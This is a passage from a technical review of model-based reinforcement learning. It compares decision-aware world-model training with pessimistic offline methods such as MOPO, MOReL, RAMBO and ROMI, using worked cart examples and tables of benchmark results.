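### Training the model and the policy together

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, gave the model and the policy a single objective, a lower bound on the true return. Write *p* for the real probability of a transition and *q* for the model's. The policy acts in the model but receives a modified reward,

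$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\log r+\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

where the original reward *r* must be positive. The middle term lowers the reward for transitions that are more common in the model than in reality. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the expected discounted sum of these rewards in the model never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. The proof relies on two facts. Weighting the model's trajectories by *p*/*q* recovers the true average return, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

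The cart has only one random event, so the inequality applies to its whole return. Averaging log(*p*/*q*) + log(return) over the model's outcomes and then exponentiating gives a bound of 11.0 at speed 3, 8.2 at speed 4 and 1.5 at speed 5. A planner that uses this bound to choose among the three speeds picks speed 3 instead of speed 5.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's. If the classifier gives a transition a probability *C* of being real, log(*C*/(1 − *C*)) estimates log(*p*/*q*). A transition rated 20% likely to be real therefore lowers the policy's reward by about 1.4.

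Training the model also raises the bound, which makes the model optimistic. In the cart example, the best model for speed 3 would predict a spill risk of 2.7%, although the true risk is 10%. The bound would then equal the true value of 11.1, because the middle term subtracts exactly what the optimism adds. Wei and colleagues describe another method that aims for the same optimistic model, but because that model gives the least noisy estimate of the true return.

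In a small gridworld with random movement, the learned model shifted the randomness towards the goal, and the program learned faster than standard Q-learning did with the true dynamics. In another grid, Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same predictions for every block of nine squares, which blurred the obstacles. The classifier term kept the policy away from the blurred areas. Without it, the policy tried to go through a wall.

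The bound holds only if the classifier is perfect, and the cautious driver's log has no real transitions at speed 5 to train it on. The penalty also hurt performance on larger robot tasks, because it discouraged the policy from going where the model was wrong and new data would have helped most. For those tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the penalty from the policy's reward, which gave up the guarantee, and kept only the new objective for the model. This version roughly matched a standard likelihood-based method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks.

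### Data made for a gradient-based planner

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested planner-made data with planners that improve a sequence of actions by following the gradient of the predicted distance to the goal. Such planners are much faster than the cross-entropy method but have usually performed worse. On a maze task, the gradient planner reduced the predicted distance but not the real distance, measured by executing the plan in a simulator. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between the two distances.

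Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning the model. One was a version of Ross and Bagnell's loop, in which they planned with gradients, executed the plan in the simulator and trained the model on what happened. The other, adversarial training, needs no simulator. It changes each recorded latent state *z* and action *a* slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model *f* on the result:

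$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\big\|^2\Big].$$

The changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ must stay within fixed limits, and *z′* is the next latent state in the original recording. A single gradient step approximates the worst change, so training takes about twice as many gradient computations as usual.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on planner's rollouts | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
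|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Each success rate comes from 50 test episodes, so the difference between 98% and 92% is only three episodes. The gains over the original model are larger and appear on every task. With adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method on these four tasks in about a tenth of the time.

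Training on the planner's own rollouts helped on only one of three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main fault. They plotted the predicted cost around a plan and found a rough surface with many false minima. Adversarial training smoothed this surface, but training on the planner's rollouts hardly changed it. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which includes a term for the planner's failure to find good plans in the model. The experiment was a limited test of the loop, since the fine-tuning made one pass through 500 to 6,000 rollouts.

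Each adversarial example pairs a changed action with the outcome of the original action, a combination that was never observed. Training on these examples therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes but adds no facts about unfamiliar states. On Wall, planning became much worse when the changes to the latent state were too large. The method restrains the optimizer as much as it changes the data, because it removes many of the false minima where a gradient planner gets stuck.

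### Training targets written by the agent

Training a model to predict the next observation can be wasteful when little in that observation matters to the next decision. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) argues that world models should answer queries that an agent initiates, and that developers should optimize them for safer decisions and better exploration as well as accuracy. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents built on language models.

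At each step of a recorded run, Cai and colleagues prompt the agent to write three statements about how the environment works and three open questions whose answers could change its next action. A retrieval program searches the recorded transitions for evidence on each statement and question. A second language model then writes a short text that corrects mistaken statements and answers the questions where the evidence allows. The agent is trained to produce this text from the current situation, which changes only the training target and keeps the likelihood loss.

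The experiments tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After the world-model training, every agent went through the same short imitation stage and the same reinforcement learning.

| Agent and environment | No world-model training | Predicting the next observation | Agent-authored targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
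| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 59.4% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 70.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |

These are average success rates over three runs. The advantage over next-observation prediction is about 6 points for the small agent and 3.4 points for the larger one, and the larger agent's advantage is not much bigger than the variation between runs. In ALFWorld, most of the advantage came from harder tasks, such as cooling an object before putting it away, where the agent has to keep track of conditions that a single observation doesn't show.

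The statements and questions accounted for about half the benefit in one comparison. Before reinforcement learning, the small agent succeeded on 24.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the full method, 18.0% without the statements and questions, and 12.0% without any world-model training. Training on next observations lowered the rate to 3.1%.

The targets contain mistakes. A panel of three language models judged 80% of a sample factually correct, and human reviewers judged 70% of a smaller sample correct. The agent writes its questions only once, before training, so they don't change as it learns. No planner searches this world model, because the same network learns about the environment and then chooses the actions. The results support choosing targets by what the agent needs to know, but the experiments don't test whether such a model is harder to exploit.

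### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Sometimes engineers have only a log and can't collect more data. Learning a policy from a fixed log is called offline reinforcement learning, and its usual safeguard is pessimism, which means giving low values to choices the model knows little about. (MuZero's search has a weaker, implicit restraint, because it concentrates on actions that a learned policy rates highly.)

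Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,e(s,a).$$

The error estimate *e* is an upper limit on how far the model's prediction could be from the truth. (The usual notation is *r* − λ*u*, but *u* is already the cart's speed.) Yu and colleagues start from an exact formula for a policy's true return η(π):

$$\eta(\pi)=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[r(s,a)-\gamma\,G(s,a)\big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat M}[V^\pi(\hat s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim M}[V^\pi(s')].$$

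Here $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is the discounted sum over the situations the policy meets in the model, and *G* is the amount by which the model overrates the next state, measured by the policy's true values. *G* is unknown, but it cannot exceed the range of possible values, *c*, times the total variation error of the prediction. Setting λ = γ*c* therefore makes the penalized return a lower bound on the true return.

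After the bend, the cart's value lies between 0 and 10, so *c* is 10 and λ is 9. *e* is the largest error compatible with the log at the 95% confidence level. At that level, the risk of a spill could be as high as 0.6% at speed 1, where the log has 500 clean passes, and 28% at speed 3, where it has two spills in 20 passes. At speeds 4 and 5, any risk is compatible with the log.

| Speed | Predicted risk | Largest error the log allows | Predicted value | Penalized value | True value |
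|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6 points | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.4 points | 11.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27.5 points | 11.9 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 98.8 points | 12.9 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 98.5 points | 13.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

With the penalty, the planner picks speed 2 instead of speed 5, which cuts the regret from 5.2 to 0.1. Every penalized value is below its true value, as the proof requires, but the penalized values rank speed 3 below speed 1.

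Yu and colleagues also proved that the chosen policy's true return is at least η(π) − 2λ*E*(π) for every policy π, where *E*(π) is the discounted sum of *e* along the path of π in the model. If π is speed 2, this guarantees that the chosen policy earns the cart a return of at least 10.9. If π is the behaviour policy, *E*(π) should be small, so the chosen policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

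In the cart example, the planner's choice depends on λ. It stays at speed 5 when λ is below about 2.7, drops to speed 2 when λ is above about 3.6, and picks speed 3, the best choice, in between. At those in-between settings, however, the penalized values are no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds. Yu and colleagues tune λ, partly because their program doesn't have a true limit on the error. Instead, it trains several neural networks and uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

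The penalty is still in use. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a generic method, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies it to policies for real robots.

### Stopping at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharp cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. A detector marks a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. Any other pair leads to an artificial stop state, where the policy receives a large negative reward at every step from then on. With α at 10 points, the cart's planner would treat speeds 3 to 5 as unknown and pick speed 2, but with α at 30 points, it would treat speed 3 as known and pick that.

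Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage, since a policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar situations. The stop state makes the cost of pessimism easier to see. If rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, the regret is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{4R}{1-\gamma}D_0+\frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha+\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

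where $D_0$ is the error in the model's starting states and *T* is the step at which the best policy first makes an unknown choice. More data reduce $D_0$ and allow a smaller α. The last term stays if the data never cover what the best policy does. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 1.3 if the best policy reaches unknown territory after 500 steps. If that happens after 10 steps, the term is 181, and the largest possible regret is only 200.

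*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar mechanism that ends a predicted trajectory at the first unreliable step. This is mathematically the same as entering a stop state with no further reward.

### Adversarial models

Another approach avoids estimating uncertainty. It considers every model that fits the data reasonably well and looks for the policy with the best worst case. For the cart, the worst risks the log allows give almost the same numbers as the penalized column, so the answer is again speed 2. RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022, approximates this with a single model trained against the policy:

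$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat M}\Big\{\beta\,V^{\pi}_{\hat M}-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term lowers the policy's value in the model, and it can do so most where little data constrains the model. The second term is ordinary likelihood training.

In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found this method hard to control. The original work set β to 0.0003. In their half cheetah example, β values up to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated returns, but at 0.05 the estimates became extremely negative. At 0.1 the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

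Their replacement, ROMI, builds the pessimism into a value-aware loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\hat M}[V(\hat s)]-\min_{\tilde s\in U_\xi(s')}V(\tilde s)\Big)^2.$$

The set $U_\xi(s')$ contains the states within a distance ξ of the observed next state. If the observed state is worth 10 and the worst state in the set is worth 8, training moves the model towards predicting a state worth 8. A larger ξ makes the model more pessimistic. In tests on half cheetah with ξ between 0.01 and 10, the estimated values fell gradually as ξ rose, and training never collapsed.

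A model trained on this loss alone can predict unrealistic next states, as with other value-aware losses. ROMI therefore trains the model by weighted likelihood. A second network sets the weight of each recorded transition and is trained to lower the resulting model's pessimistic value loss. On the two datasets where Qiao and colleagues compared the methods, weighting gave smaller prediction errors and a better policy than using the value loss directly.

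On 12 standard datasets from simulated running and hopping robots, where an expert scores about 100 on each, ROMI scored a total of 953.5, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO and 769.6 for MOPO. A method that bases its penalty on how often similar situations occur in the data came close, at 927.5. On nine datasets from a second benchmark, ROMI totalled 472.2, barely ahead of CQL, which uses no world model and totalled 466.3. ROMI also takes more computation than RAMBO, and engineers have to set ξ before training.

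Wei and colleagues suggested that decision-aware training could simplify pessimistic penalties or make them unnecessary. ROMI is decision-aware and still relies on pessimism.

### Confident errors

Pessimism based on uncertainty estimates fails when a model is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. In the cart example, suppose the engineers fit many straight lines to random resamples of the log and use their disagreement as *e*. The lines differ only because the resamples include different numbers of the few spills, so their predictions for speed 5 have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, while the true error is 88 points. With λ = 9, the penalty at speed 5 is about 0.1 instead of 8.9, and the planner still picks speed 5. The lines agree because they share the same wrong assumption, so their agreement is not evidence about the risk at speed 5.

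Defenders of pessimism can reply that better estimates exist. Counting how often each speed appears in the log would reveal the problem, and the count-based method's score of 927.5 shows that counting can also work with continuous states. But for camera images, someone has to decide which situations are similar enough to count together, and a poor measure of similarity can also hide an error. Adversarial models avoid explicit estimates but still depend on the class of models. If the class contained only straight lines, no line that fitted the log well would predict a 90% risk at speed 5.

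### Good options that pessimism rules out

A pessimistic planner also rejects choices that would have worked, as the cart's planner did with speed 3. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector can mark a situation as unknown even though the model is accurate there, because it lacks the data to guarantee that accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the data include expert behaviour. In MOPO's original results on hopper data that included expert runs, for example, imitating the data scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. The same program without the penalty averaged 56.0, though its scores varied widely between runs.

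Some of this loss depends on the method used. On a newer version of the hopper data, Qiao and colleagues report scores of 84.5 for MOPO and 110.5 for ROMI. Some loss is unavoidable, because no one can tell from a fixed log whether an untried action is good or disastrous. Kidambi and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no offline method can have a better worst-case guarantee than their method's.

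Pessimism doesn't always keep a policy close to the old one, either. Yu and colleagues took data from a half cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best run in the data scored 1,809 and MOPO without its penalty averaged 2,971. When they rewarded a four-legged robot for running at an angle instead of straight ahead, MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best run in the data and 14 without the penalty.

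If engineers can safely test policies in the real system, a high penalty can be counterproductive because it discourages exploration, as Eysenbach and colleagues found. The cart's engineers would learn more from a few dozen supervised passes at speed 4 than from any penalty.

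## Whether decision-aware training still helps when the model is large enough

When a model can represent the true system and has enough data, likelihood training learns the true distribution, and decision-aware training can't improve on that. Raeth and Ludwig (2026) explain why in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, for models that forecast by drawing random samples. They train these models with a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose average is lowest only when the forecast matches the true distribution. Negative log-likelihood is another such loss. The average loss from decisions made with a forecast is also lowest under the true distribution, although other forecasts that lead to the same decisions do equally well. The true distribution therefore minimizes both losses, and the choice between them matters only for models that don't learn it.

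Decision-aware training is usually thought to help because it makes better use of scarce capacity. If that is the only reason, the gain should disappear as networks grow. But a large network can also be wrong because it has too little data or because its inputs leave out something that affects the outcome, and more capacity fixes neither problem. Decision-aware training is not always the better remedy for limited data, however, as the one-shot theorems for well-specified models showed.

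### Hopper with smaller networks and extra inputs

Voelcker and colleagues tested the capacity explanation on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state has 11 coordinates. They trained a policy on short runs simulated by a learned model, which they trained either by likelihood or with VaGraM, a method that weights the error in each coordinate by the slope of the value function. The full-size model combined seven networks, each with four hidden layers of 200 units. They then reduced the networks to three layers of 64 units, and later to two layers of 64. They repeated each setting 16 times.

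At full size, the likelihood loss and VaGraM both led to a reward of about 3,200. With smaller networks, the likelihood models quickly got worse, and with two-layer likelihood models the robot couldn't stay upright even briefly. VaGraM kept almost all of its original performance with the smaller networks.

The weighting explains only part of the gap. The likelihood models predicted a variance as well as a mean, while VaGraM's models predicted only the next state. When Voelcker and colleagues trained small models of this simpler kind with plain least squares, the robot received significantly more reward than with the likelihood models, though longer training was unstable. VaGraM still did consistently better than plain least squares.

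Another experiment changed the task instead of the network. It added distractor coordinates that had no effect on the robot or the reward. These followed their own nonlinear rule and jumped back to a starting point when they grew too large. With 5 distractors, VaGraM and likelihood both still worked. With 10 or 15, VaGraM earned much more reward. Plain least squares did no better than likelihood here, so the type of model does not explain this gap. With 20 distractors, neither VaGraM nor likelihood kept the robot upright consistently.

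These results support the capacity explanation and show that "large enough" depends on the task. A model that is more than large enough to predict Hopper's 11 coordinates may be too small when it must also predict 15 irrelevant ones, and camera images contain far more irrelevant detail than that.

The failure at 20 distractors probably has another cause. Voelcker and colleagues attribute it to the value function, which had too few samples to learn which coordinates mattered. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a small gridworld where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 state coordinates have no effect on the task. Wang and colleagues fitted a value function using a learned model and measured how much the estimated value changed when they resampled each coordinate. This measure gave the irrelevant coordinates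 about 40% of the total weight. A decision-aware loss can save model capacity, but learning which coordinates matter takes data.

### What a theorem about wrong models proves

A digital twin is a virtual model of a particular real system, such as a patient or a factory. People often use one to compare a few candidate policies, such as five treatment plans, so the twin has to rank them correctly. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the usual training on one-step predictions is poorly suited to ranking policies.

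Their first theorem covers model classes that exclude the truth. It states that for the model with the lowest one-step loss, there is always some reward function and some set of policies that the model ranks wrongly. The proof constructs a bet. Since the model is wrong somewhere, there is an action after which some set of outcomes has a true probability *p* but a predicted probability *p̂*. Suppose *p̂* is the smaller. Let this action pay 1 if one of those outcomes occurs, and let another action pay a fixed amount *c* between the two:

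$$\hat p<c<p.$$

The bet is really worth *p*, so it is better than the fixed payment. The model values it at *p̂* and ranks it below.

In the cart example, the best straight line for data covering all five speeds equally has a slope of 0.16. It predicts a 68% chance that the load survives speed 3, but the true chance is 90%. A planner using this model would therefore choose a certain 0.8 over a bet that pays 1 if the load survives speed 3.

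The second theorem shows that if another model in the class predicts a higher probability for those outcomes, then for some value of *c* that model ranks the two actions correctly while the lowest-loss model still ranks them incorrectly. For example, a line with a slope of 0.05 predicts a 90% chance of an intact load at speed 3, so the planner would take the bet.

The proof uses a reward chosen to exploit a known error, so it doesn't show how often likelihood training misranks policies that anyone cares about. It also works for any model with an error in a situation the data cover, including a model trained on decisions or a huge network with one error left over from limited data. The theorem is a reason to say which decisions a model is for, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model capacity.

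### Training on the order of policies

To train a twin for ranking, Amad and van der Schaar start from Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It changes only in jumps, so they replace it with a smooth version. Let Δ be the true difference in value between policies *i* and *j*, let Δ̂ be the difference the twin predicts, and let 𝒞 be the set of all pairs. The ranking loss is

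$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal C}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\Big)\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\hat\Delta_{ij}}{\alpha}\Big),$$

where α controls the smoothness. Take a single pair with α = 1 and a true difference of 2. If the twin predicts −0.5, the loss is 1.45, and if it predicts +0.5, the loss is 0.55. If the true difference is only 0.1, the same predictions give 1.05 and 0.95. Pairs that are nearly tied therefore have little influence on training.

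The true differences are usually unknown, so Amad and van der Schaar estimate them from the log. Estimating a policy's value from data that other policies collected is called off-policy evaluation. Their method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a separate network *Q* for each candidate policy π so that

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

on the recorded transitions. This is the Bellman update applied directly to data, without a world model. Averaging *Q* over the starting states, with actions chosen by π, gives an estimate of the policy's value. During training, the twin simulates each policy for 20 steps (50 for one task), and *Q* supplies the value of the remaining steps. The full loss adds a small share of the ranking loss to the usual likelihood loss.

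An engineer could rank the policies by these estimates without building the twin. Amad and van der Schaar build one because a doctor can inspect a simulated course of treatment and reject it if it looks impossible, while *Q* returns only a number.

### One neuron, and a noisy log

Their most direct test of capacity uses a system with two independent parts. A "decoy" part changes by large amounts and doesn't affect the reward:

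$$x_d'=500\sin(x_d),\qquad x_c'=x_c+0.01\,a.$$

The reward is the "critical" part, $x_c$, so always choosing *a* = 1 is better than always choosing *a* = 0.9. The network compresses the state and action into a single number before predicting both parts, so it can't represent the two motions exactly. Over 20 training runs, least squares ranked the two policies correctly 20% of the time, and training with the ranking loss 100% of the time.

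The test clearly shows a model fitting the decoy at the expense of the critical part, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. The decoy varies so much more than the critical part that it dominates the squared error. Rescaling both parts to the same spread, as Amad and van der Schaar do in their larger experiments, might have helped without any decision-aware loss. The second half of the network also receives the action directly, so the bottleneck doesn't prevent it from learning that a larger action raises $x_c$.

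The 100% result also calls for caution because the ranking loss used the policies' true values as targets. With two policies, this amounts to telling the model which one is better. The same is true of the next test and of another in which a straight line approximates a cubic curve.

Amad and van der Schaar present the next test as a case of partial observation. The next state is the current state plus the action plus a hidden variable with a standard deviation of 5. One policy always chooses 0.01 and the other always chooses −0.01, and the reward rises with the state. Models trained with least squares ranked the policies correctly in 65% of 20 runs, compared with 100% for models trained with the ranking loss.

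But the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step, independently of the action, so it acts as ordinary noise. The average next state is the current state plus the action, which even a linear model can represent. The difficulty is that the log has only 100 transitions, so the estimated effect of the action has a standard error of about 0.87, while the true effect is 1. A straight line fitted by least squares would get the sign right about seven times in eight, and almost always with 1,000 transitions. The network, which had 16 hidden units, did worse than the straight line should, probably because it was flexible enough to fit the noise. A larger network would not have solved this problem.

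### Six control tasks

The main experiments use six simulated control tasks, from a pendulum to the four-legged Ant. For each task, Amad and van der Schaar saved six policies at evenly spaced points in a single training run and recorded data from all of them. They trained twins using five kinds of network, including a transformer and a plain feed-forward network, with ten runs each. This time the ranking targets came from fitted Q-evaluation.

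Adding the ranking loss cut average regret from 4.08 to 1.88 and raised the average rank correlation with the true order from 0.45 to 0.66, but it also increased the one-step squared error by 17%. The ranking loss gave the better result in 83% of the combinations of task, network and measure. The average regret should be read with caution because reward scales differ between tasks and a few tasks dominate the average, a problem the rank correlation doesn't have.

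Amad and van der Schaar conclude that the advantage persists even with expressive models. But their networks had hidden layers of only 64 units, and they did not vary the width. The plain feed-forward network had two such layers, the same size as the smallest network in Voelcker and colleagues' Hopper experiments, where likelihood training failed. The results on the six tasks therefore don't show whether the advantage persists when the model has ample capacity.

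They also compared the twins with other methods. The table gives the regret of each method. For the likelihood twin and the ranking-trained twin, it uses the best kind of network in each task, which gives those two an advantage over the rest.

| Task | Likelihood twin | Ranking-trained twin | Fitted Q-evaluation alone | Adapted VaGraM | MOReL | MOPO | ROMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.18 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
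| Lunar lander | 1.41 | 0.45 | 2.51 | 25.47 | 21.06 | 1.45 | 8.50 |
| Hopper | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 8.50 | 0.64 |
| Walker | 0.55 | 0.21 | 1.18 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 8.13 | 0.25 |
| Half cheetah | 2.77 | 0.55 | 1.29 | 6.62 | 5.08 | 9.57 | 13.45 |
| Ant | 7.10 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 12.50 | 5.12 | 11.98 | 6.14 |

An adapted version of VaGraM, a decision-aware method, had higher regret than the likelihood twin in all six tasks, which is evidence that a decision-aware loss does not always make better use of limited capacity. The result counts less against the original VaGraM, which ignored the distractors on Hopper by weighting each coordinate separately. The adapted version gives each transition a single weight, and it used only the plain feed-forward network.

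The results also depended on the form of the ranking loss. Two alternatives, a hinge loss on pairs and a loss on the whole list of policies, gave better average rank correlations than likelihood training but worse average regret, at 4.57 and 11.51 respectively.

On the whole, the pessimistic methods ranked the policies no better than likelihood training did. MOReL had lower regret in three tasks and higher regret in the other three, and MOPO had higher regret in all six. Every candidate policy had contributed to the log, so there was little need for pessimism, but a penalty could still change the policies' order.

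The comparison with fitted Q-evaluation, which supplied the ranking targets, is the hardest to reconcile with the capacity explanation. Fitted Q-evaluation had lower regret than the ranking-trained twin in three tasks and higher regret in the other three. Its average rank correlation across tasks was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the ranking-trained twin and 0.61 for the likelihood twin. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a good estimator. But the ranking-trained twin did better than fitted Q-evaluation on the walker and half cheetah, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

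Most of the improvement in rank correlation in this comparison came from HalfCheetah and Ant. The network may have been too small for Ant, since its width was fixed and Ant has the most coordinates. But the improvement on Ant is also consistent with too little data, since a larger state takes more data to learn and Ant's log was no longer than Hopper's.

### Separating capacity, data and missing information

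Raeth and Ludwig varied the amount of training data and kept the network the same. In their simulated task, a decision-maker chooses how much to spend on protection against a hazard. Adding the decision cost to the standard loss reduced cost most with small training sets, starting at 400 examples, and the benefit shrank as the data grew until it vanished at 12,800. At that size, the chosen actions were still slightly closer to the best ones, but not enough to reduce cost measurably. The experiment used a single simulated dataset with three training runs at each size, so the exact point where the benefit vanishes is uncertain.

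Raeth and Ludwig also found that the gain depends on how much error the standard loss leaves where errors are costly. In a wind-power task, an operator promises an amount of power in advance and pays a penalty for any shortfall. Errors are costly in the roughly 5% of observations when the wind is so strong that the turbines shut down. With one of their two types of model, decision-aware training consistently helped in these cases only at the highest penalty. When they switched to a biased version of the standard loss, which leaves larger errors in rare cases, decision-aware training helped at every penalty they tried. The network and the data were the same, so neither capacity nor sample size can explain the difference.

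*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) tests the other direction for one-shot problems, where the model becomes less able to fit the costs. It fits a linear model to costs that follow a polynomial of degree 1 to 4, with the sample fixed at 80 observations. As the degree rises, the error from the linear model class grows and the decisions get worse with every method, but less sharply with a decision-aware loss.

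In the gridworld of Wang and colleagues, more data helped much more than a different weighting. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, which is probably ample for an 8 × 8 grid. With equal weights on all coordinates, the planner reached the goal in 47% of episodes when the model was trained on 4,000 transitions, 70% with 12,000 and 75% with 20,000. With 20,000 transitions, giving the relevant coordinates more weight cut success to 35%, and leaving the irrelevant ones out of the loss cut it to 4%. The model's predictions are fed back in as inputs, so coordinates given little or no weight soon take values that did not occur in the training data. Giving more weight to the rare moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door led to 79% success, which is too close to 75% to be a clear improvement.

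Neither more data nor a larger network can supply information that the log doesn't record. Suppose the cart's driver takes the bend at speed 4 only when the load is strapped down, and the log doesn't record the straps. If strapped loads fall off 5% of the time, any model fitted to the log will predict a 5% risk at speed 4, while the risk for an ordinary load is 40%. The planner then chooses speed 4, for a regret of 1.7. Fitted Q-evaluation would make the same mistake because it learns from the same log, so a ranking loss based on it would not help, but one with targets from real trials could.

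Hidden information can also build up over time, so a model needs a memory of past observations. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) fits models with different memory sizes to such a process. Larger memories improved predictions over a limited horizon. But in the long run, the model with 100 memory states made worse decisions than those with 18 or 479, because its prediction settled on the wrong side of the threshold between two actions. Increasing a model's capacity therefore doesn't guarantee steadily better decisions, even when it improves prediction.

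The explanations lead to different predictions about the gain, meaning the reduction in regret compared with likelihood training.

| Main source of error | More data, same network | Larger network, same data | Missing inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain remains |
| Too little data | Gain shrinks | Gain remains or grows | Gain remains |
| Missing information | Gain remains if the targets are right | Gain remains if the targets are right | Gain shrinks |

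To tell them apart, an experiment could train twins on the same six control tasks while varying the hidden layers from 16 to 1,024 units, varying the logs from 1,000 to a million steps, and either including or hiding the robot's velocities. Computing the ranking targets from the simulator's true values would keep errors in fitted Q-evaluation out of the comparison. If the gain disappears in wide networks with long logs and complete inputs, it comes from a scarcity of capacity, data or inputs.

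The experiment would also need a twin trained to predict states accurately over the same 20-step simulations, without a ranking loss. The likelihood twins trained on single steps, while the models with the ranking loss also trained on simulations of 20 steps or more. Some of the gain on the six tasks may come from training on longer simulations, which is also possible with likelihood training.

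## Whether the error moves to what the loss leaves out

After decision-aware training, the optimizer may be given new options, constraints or rewards, and its choice may then depend on predictions that the loss left out. Sceptics suspect that the training only moves the error into those predictions. Supporters reply that much of what a model learns for one set of decisions also helps with others.

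### A straight line through a cubic curve

Amad and van der Schaar give an example that is small enough to work out by hand. An action *a* changes a system's state *x* by *a* − *a*³, plus some noise, and the reward rises with the state. The model assumes that the change is proportional to the action:

$$x'=x+a-a^3+\text{noise},\qquad \hat x'=x+\beta a.$$

The training data contain actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. Three candidate policies always take the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, respectively. On average, they change the state by −0.385, 0 and 0.385 per step, so the third policy is best.

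Least squares gives the slope

$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb E[a(a-a^3)]}{\mathbb E[a^2]}=1-\frac{\mathbb E[a^4]}{\mathbb E[a^2]}=1-\frac{1.0125}{0.75}=-0.35.$$

The slope is negative because large actions dominate the squared error, and for actions above 1 or below -1 the cubic term outweighs the linear one. The model therefore ranks the three candidates in reverse order.

Amad and van der Schaar's ranking loss leads to a positive slope, and any positive slope ranks the candidates correctly. A slope of 0.66 also matches the true effect of all three candidates. But its mean squared error over the data, excluding noise, is 1.03, about four times the 0.26 of least squares. Compared with least squares, it reduces the error at the action 0.58 from 0.59 to zero but increases the error at the action 1.5 from 1.35 to 2.87.

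As long as the choice is among those three candidates, the extra error does no harm. Now suppose a planner can choose any action within a given range.

| Allowed actions | Best true effect | Least squares picks | True effect | Slope of 0.66 picks | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.58 to 0.58 | 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.385 | 0.58 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.385 | −0.8 | −0.288 | 0.8 | 0.531 | 0.288 |
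| −1 to 1 | 0.385 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.664 | 0 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.875 | −1.5 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 0.995 | −1.875 |

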